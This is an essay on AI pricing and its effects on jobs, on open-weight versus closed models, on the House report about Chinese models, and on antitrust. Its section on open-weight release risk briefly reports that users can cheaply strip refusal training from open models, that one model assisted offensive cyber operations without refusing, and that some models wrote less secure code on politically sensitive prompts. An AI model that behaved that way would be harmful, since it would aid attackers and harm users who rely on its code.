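When cheaper models are available, customers can bring down the average price by switching to them. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token fell 39 per cent in a month, even though the price of renting AI chips rose 4 to 11 per cent. Yet overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) reports 129 price cuts and 123 increases that month, and no price change for 83 per cent of paid models. If the two sets of figures describe similar customers, most of the fall came from people switching to cheaper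 models.

### When is a task worth automating?

A firm saves money by automating a task when buying the AI and fitting it into the work cost less than the wages for that task.

Suppose an insurance clerk earns $24 an hour and spends ten minutes on each claim, which costs $4 in wages. AI can process a claim for 50 cents, but the insurer must also pay for setting up the system, checking its answers and correcting its mistakes. If those costs come to $3 per claim, the total is $3.50 and the insurer automates, but if they come to $3.70, the total is $4.20 and the clerk keeps the work.

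If competition cuts the price of the AI by 80 per cent, to 10 cents, the total for the second kind of claim falls to $3.80 and the clerk loses that work. But the cut only changes the decision for claims with other costs between $3.50 and $3.90. A complicated claim that needs $5 of checking would stay with the clerk even if the AI were free. A further 80 per cent cut would affect only claims with other costs between $3.90 and $3.98.

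A given percentage cut in AI prices does less to speed the replacement of workers as AI gets cheaper. It matters most for long tasks on expensive models, where the AI still costs a large fraction of the worker's wage. For other tasks, a more reliable model that needed less checking would put the worker's job at far greater risk than a cheaper one would.

### The layoff trap

Other firms face the same decision as the insurer. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry in which every firm can replace its workers, and those workers are also the industry's customers. In the model, N is the number of firms that use AI, not the number of AI providers. Competition among providers affects the model only through the price that firms pay for AI.

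Suppose ten firms each pay a wage of 1 per task. AI costs *c* per task, plus an integration cost that rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. A worker spends half her income on the industry's products and, if she loses her job, recovers 30 per cent of that income elsewhere. Each lost job therefore costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales. The ten firms share that loss equally, so the firm that cut the job loses only 0.035 and its rivals lose the other 0.315.

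Each firm keeps automating until the next task would cost as much with AI as with a person, counting its own small loss of sales. That gives

share automated = 1 − c − 0.035.

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole 0.35 and automate 1 − c − 0.35, or nothing if that is negative.

| Price of AI | Automated by ten competing firms | Best for their joint profit | Excess | Loss of workers' income |
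|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.5% | 0% | 16.5 points | 12% |
| 0.3 | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points | 47% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 55% | 31.5 points | 61% |

At an AI price of 0.8, each firm ends up worse off by about 4 per cent of its original wage bill. No firm would gain by being the only one to stop replacing workers, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales. At 0.3, firms make slightly more than they did without AI, but less than they would if they all held back.

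Automation rises with each fall in the price of AI in the table, but the excess stops growing once the price is below 0.65. Below that price, the firms would want to automate more even if they acted together. At a price of 0.1, workers would still lose nearly 39 per cent of their income under the plan that suits the firms best.

The price of AI affects automation more here than the number of firms using it does. At a price of 0.3, two firms would automate 52.5 per cent of tasks and ten would automate 66.5 per cent, a difference of 14 points. Cutting the price from 0.8 to 0.3 would raise the share of tasks automated by 50 points.

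Suppose AI costs 0.3 to supply and a monopoly provider charges 0.4. Ten firms would then automate 56.5 per cent of their tasks. If competition between providers drove the price down to cost, the firms would automate 66.5 per cent. If a technical advance also halved the cost to 0.15, and competition again drove the price down to cost, they would automate 81.5 per cent. Competition can remove a given profit margin only once, but technical progress can keep lowering the cost. Over several years, competition therefore probably speeds replacement more by pushing providers to improve their technology than by reducing their profits.

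Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's rivals, which is 0.315 here. With AI costing 0.3, the tax would reduce automation from 66.5 per cent to the joint optimum of 35 per cent. A tax on profits would not do this, because it takes the same share of profit whatever the firm decides and so leaves the most profitable choice unchanged. A universal basic income would support workers, but each firm would have just as much reason to automate. If the government spent the tax revenue on retraining, and this raised the share of income that displaced workers recover from 30 to 60 per cent, the right tax would fall to 0.18.

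Collecting the tax would be harder than calculating it. Tax inspectors can ask for payroll and purchasing records, but those records would show no lost jobs at a new insurer that never employed clerks. Firms could also move the work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate or impose charges at the border.

### Wages, spending and prices

These numbers are based on a fixed wage, but displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which should push wages down and make automation less attractive. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.8 while AI stayed at 0.3, ten firms would automate about 47 per cent of their tasks instead of 66.5 per cent, and the excess would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to about 25. More people would keep their jobs, but at four-fifths of the old pay. Cheap AI also cut the pay of a worker who kept the job in the earlier bargaining example.

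The assumption about spending is less plausible, because few people spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. If the figure were 5 per cent, the excess would be only about three points. The missing spending would then hurt other industries, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a single-industry model understates the problem. But a model of the whole economy would also need a government and a central bank, which usually try to prop up spending when it falls.

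Owners also spend money, but the basic model assumes they spend none of it on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits on those products, the excess would fall only from 31.5 to about 29 points, because rivals would still bear most of the lost sales.

Much depends on what displaced workers earn afterwards. If they recovered all their former income, there would be no excess automation, although firms would automate 70 per cent of tasks, slightly more than before. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra sales would go to their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers displaced in the past have usually had large, lasting losses of earnings.

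A more serious omission is the benefit to workers when cheap AI lowers prices. In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates. An extension lets AI produce more per task, which increases the excess automation because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, and they all expand together. But the model measures welfare in money rather than goods, so it doesn't count the gain to a worker whose wage buys more.

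AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) bases its whole case on that gain. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers farmed. Under 2 per cent do now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Farmers now sell corn for 10 cents a pound, while corn chips cost $4 a pound. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, where people still do much of the work.

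On this argument, AI that is barely cheaper than workers is the worst kind for them. If a person provides a service for $100, AI that provides it for $95 replaces that person and saves the customer at most $5. AI that provides it for $5 also replaces the person, but it saves the customer up to $95 to spend on things that people still make. Price competition among AI providers would then help workers as a group when the job would be lost at either price.

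Workers who lose their jobs may not be among those who gain. When threshing machines spread through England, farm labourers who had relied on threshing for winter wages rioted in 1830, though there were few or no riots where other work was available. The argument also depends on there being plenty of work that AI can't do, and it fails if AI can do everything.

### Would dearer AI protect workers?

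An AI provider with the power to charge more can hurt workers, even though higher prices might seem to protect their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how, using a model of a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. In one part of the economy, firms that adopt AI no longer need unskilled workers. These workers crowd into the rest of the economy, where their wages fall.

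Suppose a firm's product costs 100 to make without AI. With AI, it costs 40 in skilled labour plus the provider's fee, so the firm will adopt AI at any fee up to 60. Once its rivals adopt AI, displaced workers become cheaper to hire, and the cost of making the product without AI might fall to 90. The provider can then charge at most 50.

At a fee of 20, the unskilled workers have already lost their jobs. If the provider raises its fee to 50, the firm still uses AI and doesn't rehire them, but its products become more expensive. The workers then have lower wages and also face higher prices, which Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". Only a fee above 50 would bring the jobs back, and the provider has no reason to charge that much because it would lose the firm as a customer.

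The provider can also charge firms a fixed fee for access. This doesn't raise the cost of producing each product, but fewer firms can afford to enter the market, so consumers have less choice. The access fee also lowers the usage fee that firms will tolerate. By Athey and Scott Morton's formula, if the access fee were a quarter of a firm's other fixed costs and customers switched fairly readily between products, the highest possible usage fee would fall from 50 to about 40. If a government capped the usage fee at 40, the provider might therefore add an access fee to make up the lost revenue. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a simple price per token with no subscription, so for now the access fee matters mainly as a way providers could respond to regulation.

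A higher price for AI can sometimes help displaced workers. If firms can adjust gradually, more expensive AI leads them to use a little more labour. Even when adoption is all or nothing, unskilled workers may benefit if the rest of the economy needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. More expensive AI then shrinks the industries that use it and releases skilled workers, and the firms that hire them must also hire unskilled workers. But Athey and Scott Morton find that higher prices usually outweigh any rise in unskilled workers' pay.

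Adjustment is gradual in the layoff model because some tasks are harder to automate than others. With a monopoly price of 0.4 instead of 0.3, people kept ten tasks in every hundred that would otherwise have been automated. The people doing those ten tasks benefit from expensive AI. Those who did another 56 or so lost their work at either price, so they have good reason to want AI's products to be cheap.

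It also matters who gets the money. A government can spend the revenue from an automation tax on retraining displaced workers, whereas a foreign provider's profits leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton's warning therefore applies most strongly to governments with no AI industry of their own, and less to the United States. But displaced American workers would also benefit little if the profits reached only a few shareholders.

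### What a company that cared about workers would charge

Some AI companies say they weigh the public good as well as profit. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what such a company should charge if it had a monopoly on AI that could do a whole occupation's work. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, one of the companies the paper is about.

A monopolist that cares only about profit follows a standard rule,

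(price − cost) / price = 1/ε,

where ε is the percentage of sales it would lose by raising its price 1 per cent. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that reflects the company's other aims. Concern for total income pushes M down towards zero, which means selling at cost. Concern about disrupting people's wages pushes it up.

They apply this to 525 American occupations, assuming AI can do each job for half its current wage. The table shows the markup over cost that each kind of company would choose.

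| What the company values | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total income | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| All of these, and a fairer distribution | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 20% |

In this model the AI's work is indistinguishable from a person's, so anyone still in the occupation must accept the AI's price as a wage. At launch, workers would earn 66 per cent of their old pay under the profit-seeking monopolist, about 58 per cent under the company that also valued total income, and 50 per cent if competition pushed the price down to cost. So in the short run a monopolist protects the occupation's workers somewhat, but everyone who buys what they make pays more.

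Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded company should normally charge less than the most profitable price, except possibly just after launch. Protecting low-paid occupations helps the poor less than one might expect. American cashiers, for example, come on average from households at the 42nd percentile of income, because many live with someone who earns more. The case for a high price also weakens as workers leave the occupation. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4 per cent leave each year, so about two-thirds would remain after ten years. If prices keep falling fivefold a year, most workers will not have time to move before AI becomes cheaper than they are.

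This analysis leads Lehr and Restrepo to oppose taxing AI, whereas the layoff model supports a tax, because the two start from different markets. Lehr and Restrepo's monopolist already charges a high price, which restrains automation as a tax would. In the earlier example, the monopolist's extra 0.1 had about a third of the effect of the 0.315 tax. Competition among providers removes that restraint and so strengthens the case for the tax. Lehr and Restrepo also find that concerns about wages and distribution carry more weight when several AI companies compete, because prices are already near cost and there is less to gain from cutting them further.

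A company with rivals would struggle to act on those concerns, because if it alone raised its price to protect clerks, insurers could buy from a rival. A publicly owned provider would face the same difficulty.

Their results also depend on AI halving the cost of a whole occupation. They note that this is at the top of the range of measured productivity gains, which runs from about 15 per cent in customer service to a doubling in some writing tasks.

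### How buyers respond to lower prices

The effect of lower AI prices on use is easier to measure than their effect on jobs, but estimates of the effect on use still disagree. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, compares models and finds that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. It describes demand as relatively insensitive to price. But more expensive models are usually better, so the comparison mixes the effect of price with that of quality.

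*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, in the short run, a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent, which leaves total spending about the same. Figures from November 2026 fit that estimate reasonably well. EconoTimes reports that paid use rose 79 per cent as the average price fell 39 per cent, and spending grew by 8 per cent. However, this wasn't an experiment, and new models released that month might have attracted use at any price.

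Using more tokens need not mean employing fewer workers. When prices fall, firms often buy better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later version of the Demirer study, in which the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an intelligence scale during 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports Fradkin's related finding that the average price customers paid had stayed roughly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. A firm that upgrades may be giving AI new tasks, or it may be getting better answers to the same questions.

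Some evidence also suggests that price has not been the main obstacle to using AI. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet in Nagle and Yue's (2025) data, closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter, at six times the price on average. If the price of tokens were all that kept employers from cutting their payrolls, more of them would have bought the cheap models. Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter, by Tunguz's count, so buyers there may have become more sensitive to price, or the cheap models may have become good enough.

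### What has happened to jobs so far

Some employers say they are already replacing workers with AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites these cases, along with more than 100,000 layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, and reports that employers attributed over half of those layoffs mainly to AI. It also cites early research suggesting that entry-level workers have suffered most.

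Announcements like these are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, and weaker evidence that falling prices are the reason. A company that hired too many people has good reason to blame AI instead of its own planning, and a count of layoffs leaves out everyone hired in the same period. Block's cuts and the layoffs of 2025 also came before the price war of summer 2026, so it can't have caused them, though AI prices had already been falling for years. Woolf traces the rapid growth of coding agents to November 2025 and credits much of it to a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5.

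Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale and speed at which their trap would show up in the data. The evidence would be an industry of many small firms that cut jobs and then earned lower profits, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are adopting the same tools at once. Researchers would also need to compare jobs for which AI suddenly became cheaper with similar jobs for which it didn't, to find out what competition among AI providers adds. The 80 per cent cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna might allow such a comparison, if researchers can find out which employers were using small models for work that people also did.

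## Do open-weight models give users control that no provider can take back?

The companies that cut their prices in 2026 can raise them again or withdraw a model whenever they like. Nobody can take back an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it, so open weights might give users leverage that doesn't depend on any provider's goodwill.

### What the weights allow

Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records. If it rents a closed model, the provider decides how long that model stays available, what it costs and what happens to the data. If the hospital runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it can keep using the exact version its doctors tested, and the records never leave its computers. It can also retrain the model on its own notes, pay another company to run it instead, or ignore new terms the maker attaches to later versions. AISI, the British government's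 AI Security Institute, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers can't change or retire an open model already in use.

Users of closed models can lose access to them, as ChatGPT's users did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 to US citizens and Anthropic suspended access to it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026). The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download and keep.

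The legal position is less secure. Tan, Vincent and colleagues note in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable. A hospital's copy would still run if Meta revoked the licence, but the hospital's lawyers would probably tell it to stop using the model. Some other licences are looser. Epoch AI classes Z.ai's GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as unrestricted, but Google's Gemma 4 as restricted.

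### What the weights leave out

Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", because using them takes computers, engineers and often further training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model yet when it came out in July, according to Govrin in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, as much as nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Smaller models can run on personal devices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

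A downloaded model also doesn't improve by itself. The hospital can retrain it, but has to find its own data because makers rarely share theirs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The hospital therefore can't check whether its model learned from a discredited medical trial, or rebuild the model without it. Tan and colleagues add that makers often keep their post-training methods and tools private. User feedback is also scattered among separate copies, whereas a company like OpenAI can collect it in one place.

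A provider's next model is the hardest thing for users to replace. Tan and colleagues warned that Meta could stop releasing weights at any time. According to Epoch AI's records, Meta offered its new Muse Spark model only through its own service in April 2026, though it later released a small open model. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has withheld the weights of some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max.

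Beijing may also decide which models foreigners can download. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The proposal would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Days later, a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). But officials had also discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A foreign government can keep using the Chinese weights it already has, but it can't count on getting newer ones.

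### How rival hosts hold down the price

Many users of open-weight models never download them. Instead, they pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. According to its records, Epoch AI tested models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai through the third-party hosts Fireworks and Together.

Suppose a job costs a host $30 in computing and the model's maker charges $46. Another host can offer the same model for $40 and a third for $35, and competition can continue until the price is just above $30. Switching between hosts of the same model also costs little, because the customer doesn't have to rewrite its software for a model that behaves differently. The firm in the earlier switching-cost example would therefore pay close to 40 instead of 55.

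Open models also limit what closed providers can charge. The closed model in that example was worth 100 to the firm. Suppose an open model is worth 80 and a host charges 25 for it, leaving the firm a gain of 55. The closed provider then can't charge more than 45, which is the open model's price of 25 plus the extra 20 that the closed model is worth to the firm.

Licences can weaken these limits. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If a maker could demand a fee from every host, all the hosts would have to charge more.

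### What it costs to run a model yourself

AISI's tests of long, simulated cyberattacks give a rough idea of hosted prices in mid-2026. At the makers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

To compare these with a self-run model, suppose GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight AI chips, and each chip rents for $4 an hour. Renting the server then costs $23,040 for a 30-day month, whether or not anyone uses it. Half an engineer's time might add $10,000.

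| Runs per month | Opus 4.6, hosted | GLM-5.2, hosted | GLM-5.2, self-run | V4-Pro, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8,500 | $4,600 | $33,040 | $119 |
| 500 | $42,500 | $23,000 | $33,040 | $595 |
| 1,000 | $85,000 | $46,000 | $33,040 | $1,190 |

On these assumptions, running GLM-5.2 yourself becomes cheaper than paying its maker at about 720 runs a month, and cheaper than Opus at about 390. But at 1,000 runs, the server would have to process nearly 39,000 tokens a second around the clock. If that took a second server, the bill would rise to $56,080 and the hosted version would be cheaper again. Hosts serve many customers, so they can spread their costs and their chips sit idle less often. V4-Pro performed less well than GLM-5.2 on AISI's tests, but it is so cheap that a firm could hardly save money by running its own model.

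Most organisations that run their own model would therefore be paying extra for privacy or control. Organisations that only want a lower price can get it from competing hosts of open-weight models. They would then depend on a provider again, but could move the same model to another host if that provider reads their data or drops the version they use.

### How far behind are they?

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

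These figures may overstate how well open models perform, because developers can train models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The measurements also leave out unreleased models.

A lag of a few months matters less once older models are good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers with such tasks can credibly threaten to leave a closed provider, unlike a bank that needs the strongest available model to find flaws in its software.

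### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had examined three companies.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Each day, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an outside developer recognised it. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the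 past year's downloads from the leading site for open models (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought for years before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar equipment. They argue that state support and copying American models' abilities help Chinese developers sell at a loss, and that these developers can tighten their terms once customers depend on them. The models may also have hidden faults. Researchers cited in the report found that some models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

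The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The chairmen would also ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

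The companies' answers don't fit the comparison with Huawei very well. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so no developer could cut off the models they already had. The chairmen also accept that using American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Their worry about hidden faults is more serious, because a company can have a model's weights and still not know how it will respond to an unusual request.

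### Leverage for firms and smaller states

Chinese models also strengthen American firms' bargaining position with American providers. A firm that had to use Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have an alternative 12 weeks further behind. If that lag reduced the open model's value in the earlier example from 80 to 70, the closed provider could charge 55 instead of 45. A broad ban would therefore cost firms less if good American open models were available first. The chairmen's narrower ban would affect mainly government contractors and infrastructure companies.

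In July, 32 companies and industry groups asked American policymakers to support open weights, partly because open models make customers less dependent on a single provider (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Some signatories would profit from this, including Nvidia, which sells chips to organisations that run their own models. On 2 December a software trade group also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

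Smaller states already use open weights to avoid building models from scratch. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed their approach, 19 adapted open-weight models, 17 built their own from scratch and 4 did both. A country that adapts an open model can improve the model's performance in the local language and keep using it during a dispute with the maker's government.

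CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* objects that a Europe reliant on Chinese weights would exchange one dependency for another. That is partly true, since Europe would still need someone else's chips and next model. But a foreign government that can refuse to supply the next model has less power over Europe than one that can switch off the current model, because Europe could keep using the current model while it looked for a replacement.

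### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that finds people misusing its closed model can ban them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a company gives up these options permanently when it releases the weights. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. According to the House report, people with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. The report also cites public accounts of an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

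Supporters of open weights reply that only a release's marginal risk, the extra danger it adds, should count against it. Tests in 2026 partly support them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, 2026). In their July statement, the companies add that defenders need capable models of their own, and that closed models aren't inherently safe either.

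But these comparisons make open models look safer than they are. The makers of closed models can watch for attackers and ban them, whereas Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations in the joint test without refusing. An open model months behind the frontier can therefore still be the strongest one an attacker can use unsupervised. The first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability adds the most risk, and a second at the same level adds little.

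The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. In July AISI put open models 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI researchers estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The House chairmen argue that America can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. These estimates come from different tests, but all of them leave little time to repair old software in banks and hospitals.

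Developers can still take precautions before a release. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach in which developers rigorously assess each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. Competition between developers could cut that assessment short.

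### Who gains the control?

At work, the employer usually runs the model. Airbnb's assistant helps with 80,000 exchanges a day, some of which support staff would probably handle otherwise. If customers and employees persuaded every closed provider to forbid using its models to secretly monitor staff, an employer with its own copy of an open model could ignore the rule and retrain the model if it refused to do the monitoring.

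Open weights can also make a fall in wages harder to reverse. In the earlier bargaining example, cutting the price of AI from 60 to 30 reduced a worker's wage from 45 to 30. A closed provider might later raise its price, which would restore some of her bargaining power. But if her employer can run an open model that does the job for 30, that increase won't help her.

A worker could also run a small open-weight model on her own laptop to help her check a contract or prepare a complaint without her employer or an AI company seeing it. That is a real gain, but it doesn't make her employer need her more.

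Open-weight models benefit governments as customers but take away some of their power as regulators. A government can order a provider to change a closed model for everyone, but it can't find every copy of an open one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Large models need large computers, so governments can also regulate hosts and data centres, though this will do little about models that run on a laptop.

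Privately run copies would also make it harder to collect the automation tax that *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the developers of their Chinese models, so a tax inspector looking for AI purchases would find only ordinary computing bills. Those bills don't show whether the computers were doing work that people used to do.

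## What can antitrust enforcement do for human leverage?

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the leading site for downloading open-weight models. Whether the purchase goes ahead depends partly on antitrust law, which restricts what companies may do to gain or keep market power. Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, or offer worse terms than competition would allow, without losing most customers. Antitrust enforcement protects customers' alternatives, which makes their threats to leave more believable. It does much less to make companies careful or to keep people employed.

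### What each tool changes for a customer

Merger control lets a government stop one company from buying another. In the earlier bargaining example, a firm paid 40 for an AI service because it could have bought from a rival instead. If its provider bought that rival, and nobody else sold a comparable service, the price would return to 60. Blocking the merger would save the firm 20, even if it never intended to switch.

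Governments can also ban exclusive deals and tying. A phone maker might agree to install only one company's AI assistant, and banning such deals would let it offer a rival's too. Tying means selling a product only to customers who also take another one. Suppose a cloud company needs Nvidia's chips but could save $10 million by buying networking equipment elsewhere. If it would then lose chips worth $30 million in profit, it will buy Nvidia's equipment even if that equipment is worse. US officials are asking whether Nvidia did something similar by offering larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

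A non-discrimination duty requires a company that controls something its rivals need to supply it to them on the same terms as to its own business. Suppose a startup sells a legal assistant that runs on a large provider's model. The provider could launch its own legal assistant and keep its best model for itself. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that control of such infrastructure will determine whether a few large companies or many entrepreneurs build future applications. The duty would give the startup access to the provider's best model, so law firms could still choose between the two assistants, though both would depend on the same model.

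Structural separation bars companies from owning businesses at two stages of a supply chain, such as cloud computing and AI models. It would remove the conflict that Anthropic described to investors, in which its cloud suppliers are also its competitors. But those suppliers also invest in Anthropic, so strict separation might cut off some of its funding.

If a government broke a model maker in two, both halves would start with the same model, so a customer who disliked its mistakes would gain little until their models diverged. Splitting a phone business from a chatbot business could help sooner, because the phone business would no longer profit from favouring that chatbot.

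### Setting rules in advance

Antitrust cases usually begin after a company has done something wrong. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules set in advance would probably work better. They divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies control the technology that the many applications depend on.

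Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. They argue that the basic structure of the supply chain is fairly stable even though the products change quickly, and that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. The record since 2024 partly supports them. Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, but model developers have multiplied and Nvidia's customers have gained some real alternatives.

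Much of their framework comes from the law on networks and utilities, such as railways and electricity. It includes structural separation, non-discrimination duties, price regulation and interoperability rules that make competing services work together. They would add industrial policy, publicly funded alternatives and cooperative governance.

Governments have adopted parts of this. Several use industrial policy to subsidise chip factories. The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for the largest platforms and obliges WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services that ask. American courts have preferred to set rules of conduct for individual companies. A federal judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and instead limited how far Google can favour itself, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*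 reports. The Justice Department praised the decision but left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. No American court has separated a cloud business from an AI model business.

AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, thinks this approach gets cause and effect backwards. It argues that companies innovate to reshape markets, so today's market is the result of past innovations and the number of firms is a poor measure of competition. That is a good reason not to punish Nvidia for being large, but it is a weaker defence of tying and exclusive deals, because a company with the best product should have less need of them.

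### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and over 200,000 companies use it, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Customers who want to leave a closed provider can find a replacement model there, and many of these models run on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face threatens this alternative to both closed models and Nvidia's chips.

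Nvidia could steer Hugging Face's users towards its own products, though it couldn't take back models that people have already downloaded, and developers can publish their weights on other sites. Axios adds that Nvidia would learn which models and datasets are becoming popular, and so might see a threat to its business before anyone else. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole industry and that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia's technology. Hugging Face seems to have worried about its independence. In 2025 it turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026).

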